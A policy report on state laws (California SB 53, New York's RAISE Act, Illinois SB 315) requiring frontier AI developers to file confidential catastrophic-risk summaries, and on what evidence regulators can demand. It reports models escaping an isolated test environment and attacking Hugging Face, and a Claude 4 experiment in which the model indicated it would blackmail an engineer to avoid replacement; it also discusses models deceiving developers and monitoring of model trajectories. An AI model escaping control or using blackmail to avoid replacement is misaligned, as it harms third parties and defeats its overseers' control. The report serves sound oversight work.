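# Technical evidence behind catastrophic risk assessments: what state regulators can require and how they can check it

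## What state offices receive today

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models use them internally before releasing them, and some models are never released. Staff use the models to write code, run experiments and test other models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws, each requiring the largest developers to send a state office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this internal use.

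An official who reads in a summary that a company rates the risk from its newest model as low cannot tell from that conclusion alone whether the company tested the model thoroughly or barely tested it. People who agree that the office needs some information about these companies therefore disagree about what else it should receive. The statutes determine what the office receives now and how much more it may request.

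### Shared definitions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first; the governor signed it on September 29, 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, then got legislators to rewrite their Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) using SB 53 as the base, though they negotiated some stronger measures back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul signed the rewritten text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Most of the definitions are nearly word-for-word the same in all three laws.

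A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model. Only large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, must submit the summary.

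Catastrophic risk means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk may come from the developer's building, storing, using or deploying the model. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
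- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The term does not cover risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, or harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of a company's shares is not property damage.

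None of the three laws defines internal use. They define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but exclude giving it to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation. Internal use is then, roughly, whatever a developer does with its own model in-house. The definition of catastrophic risk lists development and use as separate activities, while the summary duty covers only risk "resulting from internal use". A developer could therefore argue that a training run or a safety test is development, and that its summaries need not cover dangers arising there. The text does not settle the question, but a broader reading seems more natural, since the laws treat a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" as an internal-use risk, and the California Legislature directed courts to construe SB 53 liberally.

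The New York State Senate text also limits coverage to models that someone develops, deploys or runs at least partly within the state. A company may therefore have no obligations to New York for a model it built and uses solely in California.

### The duty to send a summary

Side by side, the duties look like this.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS) |
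| Default interval | Three months | Three months | Three months |
| Another "reasonable schedule" | Developer sets it and notifies Cal OES in writing | Developer requests it; the office must agree | Developer sets it and notifies the agency and the attorney general; the agency may have to agree |
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with no separate date for this duty |
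| Who may read it | Staff with "a specific need to know" | Staff "authorized to know" | Staff with "a specific need to know", in the agency and the attorney general's office |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The states differ most plainly on the schedule. In California, a developer that finds three months too frequent can pick another interval and inform Cal OES, and the only limit is that the interval be "reasonable". New York's office can refuse the developer's choice. The Illinois clause ends "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency", which is ambiguous because the agreement could apply to the schedule or only to the updates. If a company replaces its internal models every few months, a yearly summary would describe models it no longer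 uses.

SB 53 doesn't specify an effective date, so it took effect on January 1, 2026, under California's general rule for ordinary statutes. The Illinois Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but many of its duties start only in 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The summary clause has no later date, so it presumably applies from 2027. Illinois does not require developers to publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, until January 1, 2028.

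That gap matters because the Illinois General Assembly, like the other two legislatures, required developers to summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The clause does not require them to make one. The duty to assess comes indirectly from the framework, where a developer must describe how it approaches internal-use risk, and must then comply with what it wrote. Without a framework, a developer could in principle have nothing to summarise. But California already requires a framework from the same companies, so the gap in Illinois makes little practical difference.

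The laws also don't list what a summary must contain. An incident report to Cal OES under SB 53 has required fields, such as the date and whether the incident involved internal use, but the summary has none. A page stating that the company assessed its models and found no material risk would arguably comply. A document that named each model, the tests behind each conclusion and the safeguards the conclusion depends on would also comply, but nothing in the laws encourages developers to provide that detail.

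All three legislatures told their offices to review developers' incident reports, but none told them to review the summaries or reply to them. The offices' duties for the summaries are limited to receiving them, keeping them secure and, in New York, considering whether to pass them to the attorney general.

### From public disclosure to confidential summaries

SB 53 provided for public disclosure of internal-use assessments until late amendments replaced it with confidential summaries to Cal OES. Outside researchers, journalists and rival developers could have compared published assessments and looked for flaws in them. Cal OES is the only outside reader that a confidential summary is sure to have.

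The amendments also left California's law more specific about what the public must learn about a released model than about what the state must learn about an unreleased one. When a large frontier developer deploys a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps it took under its framework. The gap is wider in Illinois, where developers must publish the summaries for released models in a machine-readable format, to make model claims easier to verify, but can send the agency its summaries in any format.

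SB 53 exempts the summaries from California's Public Records Act, and Illinois exempts them from its Freedom of Information Act. California's constitution requires legislators to justify any new limit on access to public records. They justified this one by finding that assessments of internal-use risk may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". A document that explains how a model got around its developer's controls could well help an attacker.

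New York meant to do the same but may have cited the wrong section. The New York State Senate text exempts reports of internal-use assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error. Until the legislature corrects it, a developer has some reason to write its New York summary as if it might become public.

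The states also have different rules on sharing. New York's office may pass summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's clause on sharing documents with the legislature, the governor or other agencies covers incident reports and employee reports but not summaries. Only California's attorney general can sue over a false summary, yet SB 53 does not expressly provide for the attorney general to see the summaries. Illinois partly avoids this problem because its confidentiality rule treats both the agency and the attorney general's office as holders of internal-use reports.

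### False statements and omissions

A developer breaks the law in each state if it fails to transmit "a compliant document" or makes a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. The ban on false statements also covers unpublished ones, so it applies to the summaries. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for these violations in court. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

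An exception covers a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so honest belief does not excuse a careless claim. But showing that a claim was unreasonable requires knowing what the developer knew when it made the claim, including which tests it ran, what the results were, and what concerns its staff had raised. The summary does not have to include any of this information.

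Omissions are even harder to challenge. A developer that sends nothing has clearly failed to transmit, but the laws don't specify what a summary must contain. If a developer leaves out its one worrying test result, the attorney general would have to prove that the omission made the rest of the summary materially misleading. The state would first have to learn that the result exists.

The separate duty to report "critical safety incidents" helps only a little here because the definition is narrow. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The other reportable incidents are harm from a catastrophic risk that materialised, and a model deceiving its own developer to subvert its controls in a way that shows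 materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. A model that broke into another company's servers and injured nobody might meet none of these conditions.

### What each office can demand

SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to ask for more than the summary, and it has no clause on follow-up questions, inspections or subpoenas. The agency must set up a confidential channel for submissions and could presumably design a form for it, but the Act lets it make rules only to designate federal incident-reporting rules that can stand in for the state's own. California also gives the heads of state departments a general power to investigate matters within their jurisdiction. SB 53 neither invokes that power nor rules it out, and whether Cal OES could use it to obtain test records is an open legal question.

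New York's office has much broader authority. It may adopt any rules needed to implement the Act, and where it finds that this would serve safety and transparency, it "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements". The New York State Senate text gives an expressly open-ended list of examples, including information after a critical safety incident and the transmission of frameworks to the office. A rule requiring developers to attach evaluation results to their summaries would easily fit this wording. A developer might argue that power to "consider" a requirement is not power to impose one. That argument looks weak because the phrase appears in a section titled "rulemaking authority", directly after a grant of power to adopt rules, but it could still be litigated.

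New York's disclosure statements are another possible route to technical evidence. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". The items listed in the law are modest: names, addresses, major owners and contact persons. It is doubtful that the office could use the general phrase to ask for technical evidence. The contact person must be responsible for "receiving inquiries" from the office, but the Act does not impose a duty to answer them.

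Illinois falls between the other two. Its disclosure statement has the same general phrase, and from 2028 the agency will also receive a report from the yearly independent audit, with the developer's redactions. The Illinois Act does not include New York's clause on additional reporting. If federal rules on incident reporting and independent audits are at least as strict, the agency must designate them, and a developer that follows them counts as complying with the whole Illinois Act to that extent. The equivalent provisions in California and New York cover incident reporting and leave the summary duty in place. If Congress or a federal agency adopted such rules, Illinois could stop receiving summaries.

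Funding limits what state offices can do in practice. New York and Illinois charge large developers a proportional share of the cost of administering their laws, so an office there could hire people able to read technical records. California's SB 53 includes no such charge.

### The attorneys general

An attorney general can sometimes use older, more general law to demand records that an office cannot. California is now testing how well this works.

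In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. The models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach its servers (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Here a model caused harm before release, which is the period the summaries exist to cover. Under the narrow reading of internal use, however, the summary duty might not apply to a test of this kind at all.

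California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of the month. His office announced the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's, were also seeking information from the company, as Singh reported in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

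Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The claims are public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*; neither that report nor the Associated Press's mentions a claim under SB 53. According to the complaint, the subpoenas yielded "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted outside communications that described selected incidents in general terms. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes that passage and the charge that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

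These are one side's allegations in a case that has barely begun. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident, had dealt constructively with Bonta's office, and would continue to do so. He added that the suit singled OpenAI out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

Whoever is right about the documents, the state's inquiry began after an attack that the company had already announced. About seven weeks after the subpoena, the state was still complaining that it did not have the records. A lawsuit can obtain far more than a letter from a state office can, because a court can order a company to hand over internal files. But lawsuits are slow, and an attorney general needs a reason to start one, which a wrong assessment that has not yet led to an accident does not provide.

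State offices also receive information from employees. California protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report evidence of a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or of a violation of the Act, to the attorney general or a federal authority. Illinois lets employees report directly to the agency. The amended New York article has no comparable section. State offices can't schedule these disclosures because they depend on an individual's willingness to come forward.

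### The records behind a summary

An artefact is any record from testing or running a model that an outsider could inspect. Four kinds come up constantly in arguments over what the office should receive.

- An evaluation result is the outcome of a structured test of a model, together with the conditions under which the developer obtained it.
- Safety test data are the tasks, prompts, grading rules and item-by-item outcomes from which the developer computes that result.
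- Monitoring outputs are what automated or human monitors produce while a model is in use: alerts, reviews of those alerts, and what came of them.
- A trajectory is the step-by-step record of one run of a model, with the instructions it received, its reasoning text, the tools it called and what the tools returned.

In this report, "trajectory" always means the record of a run. People in the field also use the word for the way models' capabilities change over time, so an office that asked for "trajectories" without defining the term could receive a chart of benchmark scores by year.

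Suppose a developer tests whether its model can break into a computer network without human help. In its summary to the state, the developer might write that the model poses no material risk of an autonomous cyberattack. The evaluation result behind that summary might be 3 successes in 50 attempts, with a two-hour limit on each. The safety test data would show how hard the networks were to break into and what the developer counted as success. The trajectories might show that 20 of the 47 failures were runs that hit the time limit halfway through a working attack. The monitoring outputs would come from employees' everyday use of the same model rather than from the test, and might include an alert that the model had attempted an unauthorized login.

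Opinions differ on how much of this a state should collect. Some think the office should ask only for the summary. Others would require developers to supply the evidence behind it. Still others would rather send in people with direct access to the models and the company's files. These could be government testers, auditors like those Illinois will require, or independent verification organizations, which are private assessors recognized by the state. California has passed its own laws for these organizations.

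## The case for asking only for a summary

Hardly anyone has argued explicitly that a state should receive only a summary. The case comes from AI companies, their trade associations and Governor Hochul of New York, who opposed stricter versions of these laws. They mostly objected to audits, technical mandates or public disclosure. Some of their reasons apply better than others to test records that a company would send to a state in confidence.

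California came close to a stronger rule in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required independent audits and let the attorney general demand unredacted copies of developers' safety records. Wiener's narrower second attempt, SB 53, at first included audits starting in 2030, but late amendments removed them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). In a letter reprinted in the committee's analysis of the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, wrote that even a summary every three months was unnecessary.

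### Testing methods change quickly

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in 2024 that the science of testing was too young for detailed rules. It offered to support SB 1047 if legislators changed it, mainly to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they cause instead of policing their precautions beforehand (Los Angeles Times, 2024). In its letter, Anthropic called this a move from "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement to a deterrence model". Its reason was that the field was "still iterating to determine best practices", according to a passage of the letter that circulated in a forum thread (*What’s the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*).

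At that point the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division to issue "guidance, standards, and best practices" to developers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Amendments removed the division, but Anthropic (2024) complained in August that the auditing rules kept some of the same power. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) explained that another state agency could now set binding requirements for the private auditors. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because it relied on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

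This is a good argument against telling companies which tests to run, but a much weaker one against asking for records of tests they chose themselves. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that SB 53 already lets companies choose the standards and methods in their safety frameworks, then holds them to what they wrote. An office could likewise ask a developer to name the tests behind each conclusion in its summary and attach the results. A company that invented a better test would send the results of that test instead. The office would find it somewhat harder to compare companies, because two companies reporting on cyberattack risk might have run tests with nothing in common.

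Hochul made the opposite complaint about the RAISE Act. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her approval message, which said the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Her objection would apply to a demand for "all relevant safety records", and Anthropic's would apply to a list of compulsory tests. A rule can avoid both objections by specifying the kinds of record developers must provide, such as the number of attempts and the tools the model had, and letting developers choose the test.

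During the negotiations that brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53, lobbyists argued that state laws should match so that companies know what to expect, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the signed Act as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". If New York alone asked for evaluation results, developers would have to prepare a separate package for one state. That is a real burden, but the benefits of matching laws don't determine how much all states should ask for.

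### Dangerous records and leaks

A summary can leave out the details in some test records that would help an attacker. A log of a biological test may contain working laboratory instructions, and a log of a hacking test may contain an exploit for a flaw that nobody has fixed. If an office collected such files from every large developer, one break-in could expose them all, and no one could take them back.

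The three trade associations raised this danger even for summaries. Without "ironclad safeguards", they wrote, the new requirements could "unintentionally make us less safe" by exposing information to criminals and foreign adversaries. They cited the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, the experts Newsom convened after his veto. But the passage they quoted is mainly about what companies should make public, and in it the experts recommend disclosing specific vulnerabilities "carefully", with advance notice to those who can fix them. That is a good reason not to send such details by ordinary email, but not a reason to withhold them from a government office that has to keep them confidential.

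OpenAI (2024) objected to SB 1047 over which government should hold the information. It argued that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, best left to federal agencies with the expertise to manage them. This is persuasive for the most hazardous biological files, since it would be odd for a state emergency agency to keep its own collection of pathogen protocols.

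Most of the records an office would need are much less dangerous than that. To judge whether a hacking test was thorough, an official mainly needs to know the number of attempts, the time limit and the tools the model had, none of which would help anyone break into a computer. An office could therefore sort records by the harm a thief could do with them, as in the following example.

| Sensitivity | Typical records | How the office would see them |
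|---|---|---|
| Low | Numbers of attempts, success rates, time limits, tools available to the model | The developer attaches them to the summary |
| Medium | Grading rules, reviews of monitoring alerts, trajectories without hazardous content | The developer sends encrypted copies to named staff, who delete them after an agreed period |
| High | Laboratory protocols, working exploits | Authorised staff read them in a secure room and take no copies |

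To set up a secure reading room, the developer generally loads the records the office has asked for onto a computer with no network connection, in a room that the developer or the state controls. Officials leave their phones outside, read and search the files, and take notes. Before the notes leave the room, someone checks them for hazardous details but has no right to change the officials' conclusions. Courts handle source code in patent disputes in much the same way.

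Reading rooms are slow, and an official who thinks of a new question a month later has to go back. The office also keeps no copy, so it depends on the developer to preserve the originals. A rule that let developers use reading rooms would have to require them to keep the files unchanged for some years.

### Trade secrets

A trajectory from a company's own research may show, besides the model's behaviour, the instructions that engineers wrote, the internal tools the model called and the experiment it was working on. A competitor would like to know all of these. Officials also change jobs, sometimes to join the industry they oversaw, and take what they learned with them.

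The trade associations wanted such material exempted entirely. They wrote that having to justify redactions "is less effective than not requiring developers to disclose" confidential information. An exemption is simpler and safer for the company, but it would also let a developer leave out an inconvenient result along with the secrets, and readers would not know that anything was missing.

SB 53 takes the approach they disliked, at least for documents that developers publish. A developer may black out trade secrets or details that would endanger security. It must keep the full version for five years and describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. New York has the same rule, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*.

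An office could apply this rule to evidence it receives in confidence. Suppose a developer removes a paragraph from a test report and writes in its place "name of training method; trade secret; no effect on the score". An official can see where the gap is and decide whether to ask about it. Developers may still redact too much, since they decide first what is secret. To discourage that, the office could pick a few redacted passages and read the full versions in the reading room.

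### Staff who can read the records

Cal OES coordinates California's response to disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. Its staff may be well able to act on a warning, but judging whether a hacking test was hard enough takes different skills. In 2024 OpenAI argued that states competing with the federal government for scarce specialists would "dilute the already limited expertise" across agencies. A year later its chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom that federal and European schemes had room for the kind of testing "that a state simply cannot do". The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), mentioned tests that require national security expertise and access to sensitive information.

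The best argument for asking only for a summary may be that a regulator is worse off holding records its staff can't understand than holding none. The records are still a target for theft, and if something later goes wrong, the developer can say that the state had the evidence and raised no objection.

Little is public about how many people either office has for this work. The Assembly committee did not estimate how many staff Cal OES would need. New York's office has better prospects because developers' fees fund it and its parent department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, though the firm gives no headcount.

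Fees of this kind could pay for expertise at little cost to the companies. If five developers equally split the cost of an office with a $5 million annual budget, each would pay $1 million a year, at most 0.2 percent of revenue for any company the law covers. An office funded by the industry might be lenient with it, but this seems a smaller worry than having no specialists, because developers can't legally withhold the fee when they dislike the office's decisions.

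Reading a test record is also easier than running the test. In the earlier example of a model that broke into a network in 3 of 50 attempts, an experienced security engineer could see from the trajectories that the time limit had cut off 20 of the failures. That review takes a few days and requires no access to the model or classified information. An office with two such engineers could ask for the records behind one or two conclusions each quarter and leave the rest with the developer. Biology is harder because few people can judge how useful a set of laboratory instructions would be to an attacker, and many of them already work for the federal government or the developers.

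In 2025, Lehane suggested instead that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would avoid duplication, and federal testers may well see more than a state could. But Cal OES would learn from a signature only that somebody else might be looking at the evidence, not what they found.

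OpenAI has since moved partly away from this position. In August 2026, after its models attacked Hugging Face without triggering any duty under SB 53, the company asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September it endorsed two California bills on independent assessors and AI auditors. In the announcement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the company still preferred that the federal government require such assessments, partly because of the sensitive information involved. OpenAI now accepts that outsiders should examine the evidence, but it has not proposed that developers send test records to Cal OES.

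### Whether fines are enough

All three states can fine a developer that lies in its summary. Someone who trusts this deterrent would say the office doesn't need the evidence, because a company will write honestly if it knows the attorney general could later obtain that evidence.

How well that works depends on the chance that the state detects a lie. If the fine is *F* and the company thinks the state will detect a lie with probability *p*, the expected cost of lying is *p* × *F*. With California's maximum fine of $1 million and a one-in-twenty chance of detection, the expected cost is $50,000. A company caught lying would also lose the trust of customers and regulators, which may well worry it more than the fine, but that also depends on detection. When a summary is confidential and comes without evidence, *p* is probably low.

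California and New York have both reduced the fine, *F*. Amendments to SB 53 cut California's maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Berman and Oberfield report that Hochul negotiated New York's fines down from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. With fines a tenth as large, detection would have to be ten times as likely to deter violations as much as before.

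The trade associations wanted to weaken the penalties further. They called a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" excessive and asked for at least 60 days for companies to correct violations. A correction period is reasonable for a missed deadline, but if it also covered false statements, a company could wait until the state noticed one and then correct it without being fined. Making fines easier to avoid is hard to reconcile with the argument that they make evidence unnecessary.

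Anthropic's 2024 proposal also differed from SB 53, the law California enacted. The proposal was meant to deter companies from causing catastrophes by holding them responsible for the damage, which could run to billions of dollars. SB 53 fines companies for missing or false documents, unreported incidents and failures to follow a framework. Someone could therefore be convinced by the proposal's deterrence model but not by SB 53's.

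Fines are even less effective at preventing honest mistakes. A safety team may sincerely report a low risk after using a test that was too easy or had an error in its grading. The good-faith exception will often protect the company in such a case, as it should, but the office would still have a wrong assessment on file that no fine would have prevented.

### What developers already publish

An official who wants more than the summary can also read what companies publish. In supporting SB 53, Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalise practices it and many other developers already followed, including "comprehensive system cards that document model capabilities and limitations". If these documents are good enough, a second, confidential set of evidence would waste effort.

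A system card is a document a developer publishes with a new model. A typical card from 2026 gives the model's results on tests of general ability and of dangerous skills, such as helping with weapons or hacking. It also gives findings about whether the model behaves as its developer intended and describes the safeguards the developer has added. The cards can contain unflattering material. The Assembly committee cited the Claude 4 card, which describes an experiment in which the model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer in charge after receiving information that the engineer was having an affair and that the model would soon be replaced.

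Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety framework. In them, it describes how its models could cause serious harm, what it knows about their ability to do so and which safeguards are in place against it, then gives an overall judgment of the risk. Of all the documents that developers publish, these reports are the closest to a good summary for the office.

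The Assembly committee noted that companies' cards vary widely in detail, which can create the false impression that some models are safer than others. Companies also normally publish a card when they release the model, which is too late for an office concerned with how staff used the model in the months before.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best measure of how much companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a company names the outsiders who tested its model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. That is close to the average of 37 in the first edition, in 2023.

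Part of this fall probably comes from changes to the index. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 to keep up with the field, which also gives some support to Anthropic's point that fixed requirements quickly become outdated. They scored several companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher.

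But several companies that appeared in both years also lost points: Mistral 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. The new indicators may explain some of these losses too. Companies that stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed are better evidence of growing secrecy. AI21 Labs, still one of the top three scorers, gave figures for its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

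The researchers' findings about risk tests matter more to a state office than the average does. Companies usually publish some results, but Wan and colleagues found that they often give too little detail about their methods for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a reader can't tell whether a model was trained on the answers.

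The same study gives some reason to doubt that trade secrets explain most of these gaps. Companies were most secretive about their training data, computing and how people use their models, all of which have obvious commercial value, but it is harder to see what a rival would gain from learning how many times a company repeated a safety test. Wan and colleagues suggest that the major developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Anthropic made a similar point about SB 53, saying that without a legal requirement, competition could push companies to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs".

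### An example: "misalignment risk is low"

Suppose a published report or a summary to the office contains the sentence "misalignment risk is low". Misalignment here means that a model pursues an objective in ways that violate human intent or the limits people have set for it. From that sentence alone, an official could not check:

- which models it covers, and whether they include one that staff started using last week;
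- what "low" means as a probability, over what period, and whether the risk has risen since the last report;
- which kinds of misbehaviour the company looked for, such as sabotaging code or hiding mistakes;
- how many tests it ran, and whether the model had the same tools and permissions in them as in its daily work;
- whether the company thinks the model is unlikely to misbehave, or thinks that its monitoring would catch the model if it did;
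- whether anyone on the safety team disagreed.

A careful company would answer several of these questions in the surrounding pages. The one about monitoring is especially important because a company that relies on monitoring would have to revise its conclusion if the monitoring failed, even if the model had not changed.

OpenAI's public account of the safeguards for its Astra model is somewhat more useful to an official. According to Lehane, the company introduced monitoring of the model's full trajectories and an alignment evaluation that the model must pass before wider internal use. An official can ask how many alerts the monitoring raised, how many staff reviewed, and what result would have made Astra fail the evaluation. Lehane's post does not include this information.

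## The case for requiring the evidence behind the summary

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written by experts whom Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, describes its approach as "trust but verify". It advises the state to draw on companies' expertise and also to create ways to "independently verify safety claims and risk assessments". The report takes no position on any particular bill. But a summary that calls a risk low is a safety claim, and nobody can verify it from the summary alone.

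*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, applies the phrase in its title to the law. It says SB 53 trusts companies to design their own precautions and "disclose the evidence behind them", while government bodies check what the companies say. That description of the government's role is generous, since Cal OES has no express power to ask for anything beyond the summary. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

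Some of the people behind the Carnegie report have since changed jobs. Michael Chen now works at Cal OES, which receives the summaries. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the California Report, has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the advisers, is at OpenAI. They did the work before they moved, so this is no reason to dismiss it, but the report's readers now include people who worked on it, both at Cal OES and at companies that send it summaries.

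Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also explain that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that later policy can use. This should ease a dilemma for policymakers, who may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The legislature would learn little about whether models are getting closer to a dangerous ability from a series of summaries that all describe the risk as low.

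Publishing more would not fully solve this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that many of the details an outsider would need are confidential, often for good reason, and that interpreting them takes expert judgment. The paper recommends independent auditors, but the same reasoning supports sending some records to a state office in confidence.

### What an office gains from the records

Most of the benefit probably comes from catching honest mistakes. Suppose the automated grader in a developer's hacking test marks a run as a failure whenever the model saves its output in the wrong folder. The safety team sees the low success rate it hoped for and reports a low risk. An outsider who read ten of the runs marked as failures might notice the problem in an afternoon.

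Records also show what the developer knew at the time. After an accident, a company can explain a vague sentence in many ways, but it can't easily reinterpret a test result it filed three months earlier. If OpenAI had filed evidence with its summaries, and those summaries had covered the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general would have had evidence on file from the start instead of having to begin with a subpoena.

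Requiring the evidence also affects the person writing the summary. Someone who has to name a record beside the claim "we tested this extensively" will quickly find out whether such a record exists.

Requiring the evidence would do little to deter false summaries at current fines. If the records raised the chance of detection from one in twenty to one in four, the expected fine for a false summary in California would rise from $50,000 to $250,000, still a trivial amount for a company of this size. Anyone who wants the evidence mainly as a deterrent should ask for larger fines as well.

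Requiring this evidence would create modest work for developers. They already have the records they used to compute their results. They would need to sort and redact those records, and a lawyer would want to review everything before they submitted it.

### How a safety case is built

Test logs alone don't explain why a company thinks its model is safe. Engineers in other industries give that kind of explanation in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The operator writes the case, and the installation can't run until the regulator accepts it.

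A safety case for the internal use of a model might contain these parts:

- The claim is that staff can use the model for programming without a material risk that it will carry out a serious cyberattack.
- The argument is that the model would have to break into a system and also avoid being stopped. Tests suggest that it rarely manages a break-in, and monitoring makes it likely that staff would intervene.
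- The evidence is a hacking test in which the model succeeded in 3 of 50 attempts, plus records of how quickly staff responded to alerts.
- The assumptions are that the model tried its best in the test, that the two-hour limit resembles the time it would have in practice, and that monitoring covers every session in which it uses tools.

The assumptions are often the most useful part for an outside reader. In the hacking test from earlier sections, the time limit cut off 20 runs halfway through a working attack. If staff let the model work overnight, the assumption about time fails, and the conclusion could be wrong even though the test result is accurate. If all 20 runs had succeeded, the success rate would have been 23 in 50, or 46 percent instead of 6.

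An official who knows the assumptions behind a conclusion can also tell when it no longer holds. For example, a developer whose March safety case assumes short tasks undermines that case by giving the model longer tasks in May, even if the model hasn't changed.

OpenAI has started to write documents of this kind. Its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argue that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unexpected ways as they grow more capable.

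The guidelines are specific enough for an outsider to check some of them. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends:

- a live monitoring system that can pause a run before it causes harm;
- storage for agents' transcripts that nobody can alter afterwards;
- a limit on how often models may recognise that they are in a test before the developer has to stop;
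- automated graders that can't see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

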